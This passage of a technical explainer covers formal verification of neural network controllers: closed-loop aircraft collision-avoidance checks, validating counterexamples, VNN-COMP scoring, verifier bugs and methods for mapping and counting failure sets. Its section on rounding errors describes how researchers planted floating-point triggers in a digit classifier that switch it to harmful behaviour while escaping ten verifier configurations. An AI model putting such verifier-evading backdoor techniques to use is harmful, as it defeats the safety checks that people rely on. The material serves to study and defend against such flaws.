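No tool checked them all. CORA and CROWN-Reach analysed two fixed pilots, one who always picks the middle acceleration and one who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. JuliaReach analysed only the first. The tools agreed wherever they tested the same case.

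The toy car's stopping-distance formula helps explain the results. An aircraft descending at speed d with upward acceleration a loses d²/(2a) feet before it levels off. It starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and has to stay more than 100 feet away, so it can lose only 29 to 33 feet. After an advisory to climb, the three choices of acceleration are g/3, 7g/24 and g/4, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (32.2 feet per second squared).

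| Initial descent (ft/s) | Loss at g/3 (ft) | Loss at 7g/24, middle (ft) | Loss at g/4, closest (ft) | Middle pilot | Closest pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 18 | 20 | 24 | Holds | Holds |
| 22.5 | 24 | 27 | 31 | Holds | Fails |
| 25.5 | 30 | 35 | 40 | Fails | Fails |
| 28.5 | 38 | 43 | 50 | Fails | Fails |

The verdicts match what would happen if the network advised a climb immediately. In the last row, the aircraft loses 38 feet even at the strongest permitted acceleration, so no advisory could have prevented the violation. Those starts are in the losing set for this rule, so the failure is not evidence that the network made an unsafe decision.

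A violation here means that the two aircraft come too close in altitude while they are still far apart horizontally. Even at the tenth and last check, 15 seconds remain until they lose horizontal separation, so a violation does not mean that a near mid-air collision has occurred.

The full rule has to hold for every choice, so a failure with either pilot breaks it. The two proofs show that both pilots are safe at 19.5 feet per second, but they do not cover runs in which a pilot varies the acceleration and so could receive different advisories later. Picking the closest approach at each step does not necessarily give the closest approach overall.

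CROWN-Reach found its violations by random simulation. Relying on simulation is less risky here than for the airplane, because the benchmark advances in whole seconds using fixed formulas, so the only numerical errors come from rounding.

### Grouping states

Reachable-set analysis stops at a time limit, but predicate abstraction can prove a rule for runs of any length. It groups together all states that satisfy the same predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions such as "the gap is at least 20 metres". One group leads to another if at least one state in the first has a transition into the second. If no chain of groups connects a starting state to an unsafe state, the machine is safe.

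In *Neural Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent and Hoffmann apply this to neural policies for planning problems whose variables are all whole numbers within fixed limits. They include a transition only if the policy picks the corresponding action in at least one state of the group. A chain may still be spurious, either because the motion does not allow it or because the motion allows it but the policy would choose a different action along the way.

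The toy car shows how the second kind arises. Suppose all runs start at 10 metres per second with a whole-number gap from 20 to 27 metres. One group contains all states at this speed with gaps of 10 to 19 metres. After one second, every car is in this group with a gap of 10 to 17 metres, where the controller always brakes. But the group also contains gaps of 18 and 19 metres, where the controller keeps the car's speed, so the abstraction includes a transition for keeping speed, which leads to a crash.

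To remove the chain, the method needs new predicates. Say the check follows the chain to a gap of 15 metres, where the controller brakes, while the transition exists only because of the state at 18. There are two ways to refine the groups:

- **Concretization exclusion** separates the state at 15 metres from all others with the predicates "at most 14" and "at least 16". The same problem then remains at 16 and 17 metres, which are still in one group with 18 and 19.
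- **Witness splitting** adds a predicate that separates the two states, "at least 18". This puts all the braking states in one group and removes the chain in a single step.

The method also propagates the new predicate back to the start. A car with a gap of at least 18 metres after one second must have started with a gap of at least 28 metres, which is outside the range of starting gaps. If the range included 28 metres, the chain would be a real counterexample.

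The refinement always ends eventually, because there are finitely many states and each round removes at least one spurious possibility. With few groups, each check of the network takes long because it covers a large region, but with many groups there are too many transitions to check.

Vinzent and Hoffmann tested 27 combinations of policies and puzzles, such as stacking blocks, sliding tiles and driving packages across a weak bridge. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units each. With witness splitting, the method settled 20 cases within 12 hours each, proving 14 policies safe and 6 unsafe. Concretization exclusion settled only 17 but was often faster on small problems. The method searched first in groups whose predicates most resembled the unsafe condition, and without this ordering it failed on seven of the 20 cases settled with witness splitting.

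They also ran bounded model checking on the same cases, with an extra check that can extend a safety proof to runs of any length. The check succeeds once every run of a given length must repeat a state, because the search has then covered every reachable state. Within 12 hours, bounded model checking found five of the six unsafe policies, one of them faster than either form of refinement, but it never reached the length needed to prove a policy safe.

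### When a search finds nothing

An empty result means something different for each method.

| Method | What "no failure found" establishes | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | No start in the range leads to a violation | Up to the last unrolled decision |
| Falsification, adaptive stress testing, NExG | None of the simulated runs broke the rule | Until the simulations end |
| Reachable sets | No start in the range leads to a violation | Up to the time limit |
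| Predicate abstraction | No start in the range leads to a violation | Without limit |

The three proofs require a finished search and hold only for the equations of motion in the query, as the single pendulum demonstrates.

A check with a time limit can miss failures that develop slowly. The toy car that starts at 7 metres per second with a gap of 14 metres is still 1.5 metres from the obstacle after five seconds, so a correct five-second safety proof would cover this start but miss the crash in the sixth second. A car that starts at 1 metre per second with a gap of 30 metres takes half a minute to reach the obstacle.

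One remedy is a longer search. Another is to avoid the time limit by using an envelope and its invariant, or a barrier certificate. A barrier certificate is a function that is positive on all unsafe states, at most zero on all starting states, and decreasing wherever it equals zero, so no run can go from a starting state to an unsafe one. In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018) derived candidate certificates from simulated runs of a neural path-following car and used dReal to look for states that violate the last condition. They started a new simulation from each such state and used it to compute a better candidate.

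## Checking that a counterexample is real

A reported counterexample can be wrong, and testers can check it in four ways, starting with the quickest. The deployed network may act differently from the one in the solver's file, so they can run the deployed network on the counterexample. The solver's version of the rule may contain an approximation, so they can test the exact rule. They can also check whether the machine can reach the state, and simulate what happens next to see whether a crash follows.

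### Running the deployed network

The deployed network is the weights plus the code and processor that run them. Most solvers model the network in real arithmetic, but processors round numbers. Rounding can therefore make the deployed network return a different action from the one the solver reported.

The toy car has such a case at v = 9.4 and p = 17.4. The exact score is 7.4 − 7.4 = 0, so the car keeps its speed, and a second later it has 8 metres left but needs 8.8 to stop. Computers normally store numbers in binary, which cannot represent 9.4 or 17.4 exactly. In single precision (about seven decimal digits), the two rounding errors cancel, the score is 0 and the car crashes. In double precision (about 16 digits), the errors leave the score just above 0, at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the car brakes and stops 8.6 metres short of the obstacle.

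Whether this counterexample is real therefore depends on the number format the car uses. A tester who finds a borderline counterexample like this can look for a clearer one nearby. At v = 10 and p = 19, the score is −1, which is too far from zero for ordinary rounding error to change its sign.

Running the network also catches simple mistakes, such as an input in the wrong units. Agate, a new tool in the 2026 competition, had a last-minute bug in the code that prepares its counterexamples for output. Ladner and colleagues counted 955 of its answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Agate finished with no points despite 254 correct proofs.

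### What the competition accepts

The organisers of VNN-COMP usually don't know the right answer to a query. So when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and its answer counts as correct only if that counterexample is valid.

In 2025, tools were supposed to submit both the failing input and the network's output. Some submissions had no output, and in others the output differed from what onnxruntime, a standard program for running ONNX networks, computed from the same input. The rules were ambiguous about such cases, so Kaulen and colleagues discarded all submitted outputs and used onnxruntime to compute the output from each submitted input.

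A right answer adds 10 points and a wrong one subtracts 150, so one error cancels 15 correct answers. Answering raises a tool's score on average only if the tool is right more than 93.75% of the time.

Recomputing the output did not settle every dispute, because some counterexamples broke the rule on one kind of hardware but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the 2025 results twice, first with no tolerance and then accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 10⁻⁶. They counted more answers as wrong with the tolerance.

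| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, tolerance 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

Each tool lost exactly as many correct "unsat" answers as it gained errors, so all the additional errors were claims that a rule holds. These claims counted as errors because counterexamples accepted under the tolerance contradicted them.

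Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance on the constraints changes the query. Suppose the toy search covers speeds from 8 to 8.944 metres per second, where the rule holds. With a tolerance of 0.001, a tool may return v = 8.945 and p = 16.946. The car does keep its speed and crash from that state, but the state lies outside the searched domain. One tool could therefore prove the rule while another "refutes" it, with both results correct for the query each tool solved.

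Since 2026 the input has had to satisfy the query exactly. The organisers run the network on it in one fixed version of onnxruntime. If the output misses a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but its answer cannot be used against another tool's proof. Fixing the version makes borderline verdicts reproducible within the competition, but not valid for every computer, since onnxruntime rounds too.

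### Testing the exact rule

The chord query for the toy car, which replaces the curved safety limit with a straight line, returns v = 8.9 and p = 16.91 as a failure. Running the network on this input gives a score of 6.9 − 6.91 = −0.01, so the car does keep its speed. The gap is below the chord's limit of 16.92 but above the true limit of v + v²/10, or about 16.82, so the failure is not real. A second later the car has 8.01 metres left and needs 7.92 to stop, so it comes to rest 9 centimetres short of the obstacle.

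This counterexample is spurious because the two numbers satisfy the straight-line version of the rule but not the curved one. The tester finds the error by putting the numbers into the original formula.

Deleting this one point from the search would achieve little, because nearby points also satisfy the chord query. Splitting the chord at a speed of 9 lowers the line at v = 8.9 to 16.83 and removes this false alarm. Other false alarms remain, but they now begin at a speed of about 8.941 instead of 8.889.

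Teuber and colleagues use exact reasoning instead of ever shorter lines. Their method, Mosaic, first searches with a fast linear verifier and approximate rules. When the verifier reports a counterexample, Mosaic applies the exact rule to the surrounding region in which the network is linear. In the toy case, this is the region where both ReLUs are on. The exact check rejects the point at 8.9 but finds the real failures in the same region, at speeds above √80.

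One of these is v = 10 and p = 18. The score is exactly 0, and there is no rounding error because all the numbers are whole. The limit at this speed is 20 metres, so keeping speed is unsafe under the exact rule as well.

### Whether the state can occur

A solver usually searches a box of input ranges, which may contain states that make no physical sense or no longer matter. In Teuber and colleagues' car-following example, states with a gap of zero or less are irrelevant because the crash has already happened. Their query excludes these by covering only states that satisfy the safety proof's invariant.

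A possible state may still be unreachable. To find out, a tester can work backwards from it. For the toy car at v = 10 and p = 18, there are two candidates for the previous second:

- If the car braked, it was moving at 15 metres per second, which is above its limit of 10.
- If it kept its speed, the gap was 28 metres. The score there is −10, so the controller does keep its speed.

A second before that, the gap would have been 38 metres, outside the 30-metre range. The failure therefore occurs only in runs that start at this state or at a gap of 28 metres and a speed of 10. If no run can start in either state, the counterexample is unreachable. Checking reachability in larger machines requires the closed-loop methods of the previous section.

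An unreachable counterexample is still worth recording. The network's decision in that state is wrong, and it becomes dangerous if someone widens the range of initial states enough to make the state reachable.

### Simulating both actions

The last check needs two simulations, one with the network's action and one with the best alternative. In the first, the car starts from v = 10 and p = 18 and keeps its speed for one second. It is then 8 metres from the obstacle but needs 10 metres to stop. The controller brakes, but the car hits the obstacle at 4.5 metres per second, 2.1 seconds after the bad decision. In the second simulation, the car brakes at once and stops 8 metres short of the obstacle, so keeping speed was unsafe.

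Other outcomes point to a mistake in the rule. If the car crashes either way, the state was in the losing set and the controller could not have prevented the crash. If the car stops safely either way, the rule is too strict.

The simulator can be wrong too. A simple one holds the car's speed constant during each time step, at its value from the start of the step, which overestimates the distance the car covers while braking. For the spurious case at v = 8.9 and p = 16.91, such a simulator reports a crash with steps of 0.1 seconds, but with steps of 0.01 seconds the car stops 4 centimetres short. A result that changes with the step size is a sign of numerical error.

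### False "safe" verdicts

A verifier can also make the opposite mistake and report that a rule holds when it doesn't. This is harder to catch because the verifier returns no input to run. One remedy is to test verifiers on queries with known answers, such as those in VNN-COMP's logic-puzzle benchmark, which has 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without.

SoundnessBench tests directly for false "safe" verdicts. Zhou and colleagues planted failures in it that attacks can't find, so any proof of safety on one of its 206 failing queries must be wrong. The table shows the three network types on which verifiers gave such proofs. Tanh is a smooth function that some networks use instead of ReLU, and a vision transformer is a kind of image network.

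| Verifier | Average pooling (20 queries) | Tanh (18) | Vision transformer (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on activations | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on activations | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 0 | not supported |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | not supported |

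The pooling errors all came from one bug in auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use to calculate bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a small window across an image and outputs the average inside it. auto_LiRPA calculated bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. In these networks it moved by a different amount, so the library returned wrong bounds, without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

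Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. PyRAT's clean record also calls for some caution, because PyRAT found none of the planted failures.

The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, but its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, the commercial solver it calls. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported that it had proved every query in a vision-transformer benchmark. No participant found a counterexample to any of these queries, so the problem was discovered only later.

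### Rounding errors in verified networks

A verifier without such bugs can still be wrong about the network on a real processor. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, gave an early demonstration using MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on integer programming. They worked with image classifiers that MIPVerify had declared robust for particular images, and looked for contradictions in three steps:

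1. Darken an image until the verifier only just declares the classification robust.
2. Find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a wrong answer.
3. Add random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel value, and keep those that move the output towards the wrong class.

The search covered 64 images with each of five ways of computing the same network, or 320 cases. In 82 of them, it found an image that the verifier had ruled out. Of those 82 cases, 32 used the method that is fastest for one type of layer but rounds least accurately.

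The darkening puts every image at the edge of what the verifier accepts, so the error rate of 82 in 320 does not apply to ordinary inputs. But *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations around unmodified test images too, within the distance at which a certificate had guaranteed that the class would not change.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that the problem extends beyond small errors near a boundary. They distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns its output on the deployed system. Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order a computer uses can depend on the processor, the software library and the number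 of inputs it processes at once.

An attacker can exploit this with a neuron that computes such a sum and switches the network to harmful behaviour when the result changes. Szász and his co-authors built these triggers into a classifier for handwritten digits. On one graphics processor, a manipulated network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly when it processed them in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

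They then tested ten verifier configurations, including several based on β-CROWN. All ten missed a trigger that reacts to the number format and another that reacts to a rare order of addition. Six also missed a trigger that reacts to more common orders. (The rare order did not occur in any of the eight environments the team tried, though a practically sound verifier would have to allow for it.)

These networks were deliberately sabotaged, a risk that matters most to someone verifying a controller from an untrusted supplier. For a controller trained in-house, borderline errors like those Jia and Rinard describe are more likely.

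### Making a "safe" verdict more reliable

The simplest defence against floating-point error is a safety margin. An engineer might verify a network for input changes of up to 0.1 but claim robustness only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard object that this guarantees nothing, because nobody has shown that the error stays within the margin. In the hardest case where their attack succeeded, the correct class led by 0.00032 before the random changes began.

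A margin works if someone also bounds the rounding error. The toy score takes three subtractions, and even in single precision its total error is a few millionths. If a proof shows that the score is at least 0.001 wherever the car has to brake, rounding cannot change those decisions. Rounding error is much harder to bound for a large network whose order of addition is unknown.

Sound rounding accounts for rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the exact result always lies between them. PyRAT does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. DeepPoly and DeepZ, two of the verifiers in the 2025 tests, also allow for rounding, yet both missed the triggers for number format and rare order. Their bounds enclose the exact output, but the deployed output can still lie outside them.

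Szász and colleagues prove that simple interval bounds enclose the deployed output if the machine always adds numbers in one known order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. They consider such strong assumptions unavoidable. A controller on a fixed processor with fixed software may satisfy them, but a network on changing cloud hardware probably won't.

Another approach is to remove rounding errors from the network. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting all weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed step sizes. Every exact result is then also a multiple of a known step, and if the error is less than half a step, rounding to the nearest multiple restores the exact value. The toy car could store gap and speed as whole numbers of tenths. The disputed state becomes v = 94 and p = 174, so the score is 74 − 74 = 0 and the car crashes on every computer.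 A solver's answer about this state is then reliable, and so is a proof for any other state.

Bugs in the verifier need a different remedy, which is a proof that a second program can check. Take the chord query for the toy car at speeds from 8 to 8.8 and gaps from 10 to 30. Both ReLUs are on throughout, so a counterexample would have to satisfy three conditions:

- v + 8 ≤ p, because the car keeps its speed
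- p < 2.8v − 8, because the gap is below the chord
- v ≤ 8.8, because of the speed range

The first two conditions give v + 8 < 2.8v − 8, or 16 < 1.8v. But 1.8v is at most 15.84, so no counterexample exists. The verifier only has to output the multipliers 1, 1 and 1.8. A checker can then multiply the conditions by these numbers, add them and confirm the contradiction. A proof with many case splits needs one such list per case, and the checker must also confirm that the cases cover the whole domain.

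A checker can be far simpler than a verifier because it doesn't search. A checker that read the pooling layers correctly would have rejected the false proofs on SoundnessBench. Zhou and colleagues point out that each existing proof-producing verifier is tied to a particular base verifier, so it can't be used to check the others' results. The VNN-COMP organisers call mandatory proofs of "unsat" a long-term goal, and in 2026 tools still didn't have to supply them.

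Even a checked proof holds only for the kind of arithmetic its formulas describe. If the formulas use real numbers, a processor that rounds can still make a different decision, so the controller also needs a bound on its rounding error.

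## Mapping and drawing the whole failure set

A confirmed counterexample doesn't show how far the failures around it extend or whether the network also fails elsewhere. Engineers need to know both before they decide whether to repair the network, restrict its use or discard it.

The toy car's failure set has a fast part, at speeds above 8.94 metres per second, and a slow part, at speeds up to 2. Their areas are 1.04 and 2.00, in a domain of area 300. School algebra was enough to find both parts, but a network with hundreds of ReLUs needs a systematic procedure.

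### Blocking a region and asking again

The most direct way to map the failure set is to exclude each counterexample from the query and run the solver again. Excluding one point at a time would never finish, because after v = 10 and p = 18 the solver could return p = 18.001, then p = 18.002 and so on. Each round therefore has to exclude a whole region whose failures are already known.

The activation pattern supplies such a region. Teuber and colleagues define a counterexample region as the largest polytope (a shape with flat sides) that contains the counterexample and on which the network is a single linear function. Their exact check, described in the previous section, then finds the failures inside it. For the toy car, the procedure takes three queries:

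1. The solver returns v = 10 and p = 18, where both ReLUs are on. The region contains all speeds above 2 and gaps above 10. The score there is v − p + 8, which gives the fast part of the failure set.
2. The next query adds the condition "v ≤ 2 or p ≤ 10". The solver returns v = 2 and p = 1, where both ReLUs are off. The region contains all speeds up to 2 and gaps up to 10, and it gives the slow part.
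3. With both regions excluded, the query has no solution, so the map is complete.

Until the search returns the final "unsat", the list of failures may be incomplete. The procedure always ends in principle, because a network has finitely many activation patterns, but every excluded region adds another "or" to the query, which can make it harder to solve.

The two regions have a combined area of 180, while the failures inside them have an area of 3.04. Counterexample regions cover the failure set, but they can also contain many safe states.

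### Keeping the exact polytopes

A program can also go through the activation patterns and keep the part of each in which the network chooses the action in question. Together, these parts form the preimage of that action, meaning all inputs that lead to it. In *The inverse problem for neural networks*, Forets and Schilling (2023) recall an old result that if a network is piecewise linear and the chosen set of outputs has flat sides, the preimage is a union of flat-sided pieces. A program can compute this union.

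Matoba and Fleuret (2020), in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, compute preimages backwards, one layer at a time. For the toy car, the calculation starts from the condition for keeping speed, score ≤ 0:

1. The score is the output of the speed unit minus the output of the gap unit, so the first output must be at most the second.
2. Each on-off pattern turns this into a condition on the inputs of the two ReLUs. If both are on, the speed unit's input must be at most the gap unit's input. If the speed unit is off, its output is 0 and the condition always holds. If only the speed unit is on, the condition never holds.
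3. Substituting v − 2 and p − 10 for the two inputs gives conditions on speed and gap. With both units on, the car keeps its speed when p ≥ v + 8.

The pieces have a total area of 188, so the car keeps its speed in 63% of the domain. The failure set is the intersection of these pieces with the states where keeping speed is unsafe.

The fast part of that set has one curved side, p = v + v²/10, so it isn't a polytope. Replacing the curve with the tangent from the earlier sections gives a triangle of area 1.00 that contains only failures. Replacing it with the chord gives a triangle of area 1.11 that contains every failure in the fast part. The true area is 1.04.

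A layer of n ReLUs can split each polytope into as many as 2ⁿ pieces, and the program has to carry each piece back through the earlier layers. In practice many activation patterns never occur, but the number of pieces still limits the exact method to small networks.

### Complete maps for VerticalCAS

Teuber and colleagues mapped the failures of eight VerticalCAS networks with 270 ReLUs each. They used nnenum, a verifier that can enumerate counterexample regions directly, and filtered out spurious regions with their exact check. As described earlier, the search was limited to level-flying intruders and excluded clear-of-conflict advisories. It covered altitude differences of up to 8,000 feet and vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second.

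| Previous advisory | Verdict | First failure (hours) | Full search (hours) | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | – | 0.35 | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | – | 0.28 | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 0.04 | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 0.08 | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 0.97 | 4.05 | 5,360 |
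| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 0.36 | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 1.39 | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 0.53 | 4.45 | 7,846 |

The search found the first failure of the "descend" network in less than three minutes, but mapping all the failures took almost five and a half hours. In one failure, an aircraft has been told to climb, and the network changes the advice to a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. Six seconds later, the aircraft has a near mid-air collision with another aircraft.

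The two safe verdicts depend on the assumption of level flight. A partial search with climbing and descending intruders found counterexamples for both networks as well.

The number of regions in the last column depends on how finely the ReLUs divide the input space, so it doesn't rank the networks by danger. The "descend" network has nine times as many regions as the one in the second-to-last row, but many small regions can contain fewer failing states than one large region. The maps still show more than the earlier search by Julian and colleagues, which produced thousands of separate counterexamples but no boundary around them.

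### Sorting cells

A third procedure divides the domain into boxes, or cells, without using the activation patterns. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, use a verifier to check whether any state in each cell breaks the rule and whether any state satisfies it. If none breaks the rule, the whole cell is safe. If none satisfies it, every state in the cell fails. Otherwise the cell contains both kinds of state, and the program cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half.

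The program can first divide the toy domain into 300 cells, each 1 metre by 1 metre per second. The second row of the table shows the result after the program divides each undecided cell into four.

| Cell size | Safe cells | Wholly unsafe cells | Undecided cells | Share of the domain that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 290 | 0 | 10 | 0 to 3.3% |
| 0.5 × 0.5 | 15 more | 4 | 21 | 0.3 to 2.1% |

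Both ranges contain the true share of 1.0%, and further splitting narrows them. The undecided cells always lie along the edge of the failure set, so the program doesn't need to split the rest of the domain any further.

With more inputs, the edge contains far more cells. Matoba and Fleuret measured this for a horizontal collision-avoidance network with three inputs. They divided each input into equal parts and counted the cells whose eight corners did not all receive the same advisory. With 40 parts per input, these made up 5.1% of the 64,000 cells, or about 3,300. With 200 parts, they made up only 1.0% of the 8 million cells, but their number rose to about 80,000. These counts are minimums, because a different advisory can also occur inside a cell whose corners agree.

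For such cells, Julian and Kochenderfer's closed-loop analysis has to assume that every advisory possible in a cell could be issued anywhere in it, which adds states that the aircraft can't reach. Those states lead to further unreachable states at the next step, so a small error can grow. Matoba and Fleuret avoid this by intersecting the reachable states with the exact preimage of each advisory before they apply the aircraft's motion.

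Genin and colleagues used cells for their simplified aircraft game. Of the 185,000 critical cubes, the solver proved 21,400 safe and flagged the other 164,000 or so as potentially unsafe. The team then searched the flagged cubes for real collisions and found them in about 90%, leaving some 16,000 cubes unresolved. A cube that contains a collision can also contain safe states, so the volume of the flagged cubes exceeds that of the failures.

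### Closing in from inside and outside

When the exact preimage has too many pieces, a program can compute an inner set that lies inside it and an outer set that contains it. For an unsafe output, states in the inner set are known to be failures, states outside the outer set are known to be safe, and states between the two could be either.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, build both sets from the straight-line bounds that α,β-CROWN also uses. Consider the toy car at speeds from 4 to 6 and gaps from 0 to 30, where it keeps its speed if p ≥ v + 8. This preimage has an area of 34. The speed unit is always on, so only the gap unit needs bounding lines:

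- The upper line, 2p/3, gives the lowest possible score, v − 2 − 2p/3. The car can keep its speed only where this is 0 or less, so the outer set is p ≥ 1.5v − 3. Its area is 51.
- A lower line with slope ½ gives the highest possible score, v − 2 − (p − 10)/2. The car certainly keeps its speed where this is 0 or less, so the inner set is p ≥ 2v + 6. Its area is 28.

PREMAP adjusts the slope to make the inner set as large as possible. In this example, a slope of 1 gives exactly p ≥ v + 8, with an area of 34. To shrink the outer set, PREMAP cuts the domain and computes new lines for each part. Cutting at a gap of 15 reduces the outer area from 51 to 42. PREMAP chooses its cuts to reduce the volume that is still undecided, whereas a verifier only has to determine whether a failure exists.

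Zhang and colleagues compared their method with Matoba and Fleuret's exact method on nine small VerticalCAS networks, each with 21 hidden units. The table gives averages.

| Method | Polytopes | Time (seconds) | Volume relative to the exact preimage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 131 | 6,363 | 100% |
| PREMAP, inner set | 15 | 10.8 | 91% |
| PREMAP, outer set | 1 | 1.0 | 104% |

The exact method could not handle the larger controllers in the study. For a controller with two layers of 256 units, PREMAP took almost ten minutes and needed 677 polytopes, all inside the preimage, to cover 75% of it. The number of polytopes rose steeply as the coverage target approached 100%, because the remaining volume consists of thin slivers along the boundary.

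*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, which computes outer sets. On a small parking task, INVPROP was faster than PREMAP and its outer sets were tighter. It also uses the output condition to improve the bounds inside the network, but this requires working back to the input from every layer, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the network's depth.

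### Counting failures

Sometimes an engineer needs only the size of the failure set, for example to choose between two networks that both fail. Marzari and colleagues define the violation rate as the share of inputs that break the rule. They count failures by treating the domain as a finite grid at the computer's resolution, but the rate can also be defined as a share of volume.

Counting failures is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because a count above zero means that one does. In the networks that encode logic puzzles, each failing input is one solution, so counting the failures means counting the solutions. Marzari and colleagues use this correspondence to show that counting failures is #P-complete, so it is among the hardest counting problems whose individual solutions are easy to check.

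Their exact counter, which sorts cells as described above, took more than three hours on networks with only two inputs. With five inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours. The team therefore developed CountingProVe, which estimates the rate from small parts of the domain:

1. Sample some failures and find their median along one input.
2. Cut the domain there, so that each side contains about half of the failures.
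3. Keep one side, chosen at random, and discard the other.
4. Repeat until the remaining part is small enough for an exact count.
5. Double the count once for every cut.

Half of the toy car's failures, by area, occur at speeds below 1.74. If the program cuts there, each side contains a failure area of 1.52, and doubling it gives the correct total of 3.04. If a poor sample puts the cut at 1.9 instead, doubling the lower side's area gives 3.61 and doubling the upper side's gives 2.46. The program is equally likely to choose either side, so the average estimate is still 3.04. A bad cut makes individual estimates less accurate but doesn't bias them.

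To get a lower limit, the program runs the procedure 350 times, reduces each result by 1.4% and keeps the smallest. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed its average by a given factor, so the probability that all 350 reduced results are too high is at most 0.8%. Applying the same procedure to the safe inputs gives an upper limit on the failures.

| Network | Inputs | Exact violation rate | Estimated range | Time for the estimate (minutes) |
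|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 2 | 20.78% | 19.7 to 22.6% | 42 |
| Random network | 5 | Timeout | 8.42 to 13.2% | 122 |
| Random network | 10 | Timeout | 74.25 to 77.23% | 300 |
| ACAS Xu 2.1, rule 2 | 5 | Timeout | 0.45 to 5.01% | 246 |
| ACAS Xu 2.4, rule 2 | 5 | Timeout | 0.74 to 3.43% | 243 |
| ACAS Xu 2.7, rule 2 | 5 | Timeout | 2.35 to 5.22% | 240 |

The ranges for the three ACAS Xu networks overlap, so they don't show which network breaks rule 2 least often. The Reluplex team considered violations of rule 2 acceptable, and counting violations doesn't fix a rule that is too strict.

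A related problem is to list all the safe regions instead of counting the failures. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2024) introduces ε-ProVe, a method for this. It uses samples to predict, with a chosen confidence, the range that covers nearly all of a region's outputs. The guarantee is statistical, so a region marked safe may still contain a few failures.

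### The probability of a collision from each cell

A cell map can show where the controller decides badly, but not how likely a collision is from there. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) calculate an upper limit on this probability for every cell. They object to plain reachability analysis because it classifies a whole system as unsafe even if the path to a collision is extremely unlikely. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex.)

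The method has three steps:

1. A verifier determines which actions the network can choose somewhere in each cell.
2. A model of the motion gives the possible outcomes of each action and their probabilities. If an outcome could lead to several cells, the program assigns its whole probability to the most dangerous one.
3. Unsafe cells start with a probability of 1. The program then repeatedly updates every other cell, always assuming the worst action that the network could choose there.

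Suppose the toy car's brakes fail in one of every thousand seconds. The car is moving at 10 metres per second with a gap between 17 and 18 metres, and the controller brakes. The car can stop in time if the brakes work but will crash if they fail in this second, so the collision probability is about 0.001.

Suppose one cell contains all gaps from 17 to 19 metres. In the part from 18 metres up, the controller keeps its speed, which makes a crash certain. The program assumes the worst action possible anywhere in the cell, so it gives the whole cell a crash probability of 1. A car with a gap of 27 to 28 metres will be in this cell one second later, so the error spreads to its cell, which also gets a probability of 1. If the program splits the cell at 18 metres, the probabilities for the nearer half and the cell leading to it drop to about 0.001.

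Sydney Katz and colleagues reduce such errors by splitting cells in which the network can choose more than one action, down to a minimum size. Their program first runs the network on the corners of each cell. If the corners receive different actions, the program can split the cell without calling the verifier.

### Reading the pictures

An action map colours each state by the action the network chooses there. Matoba and Fleuret drew such a map from exact polytopes for one angle of approach between two aircraft. Julian and Kochenderfer had instead run the network on a fine grid. A grid can distort small areas or miss them. Testing the centre of each 1 × 1 cell in the toy domain marks 5 of the 300 cells as failures, or 1.7% of the domain instead of the true 1.0%. On a 5 × 5 grid, whose cells measure 6 metres by 2 metres per second, none of the centres fails, so the map shows no failures.

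An action map also needs the safety rule beside it, because the same action can be safe in some states and unsafe in others. The toy car keeps its speed in 63% of the domain, but doing so is unsafe in only a small part of that area.

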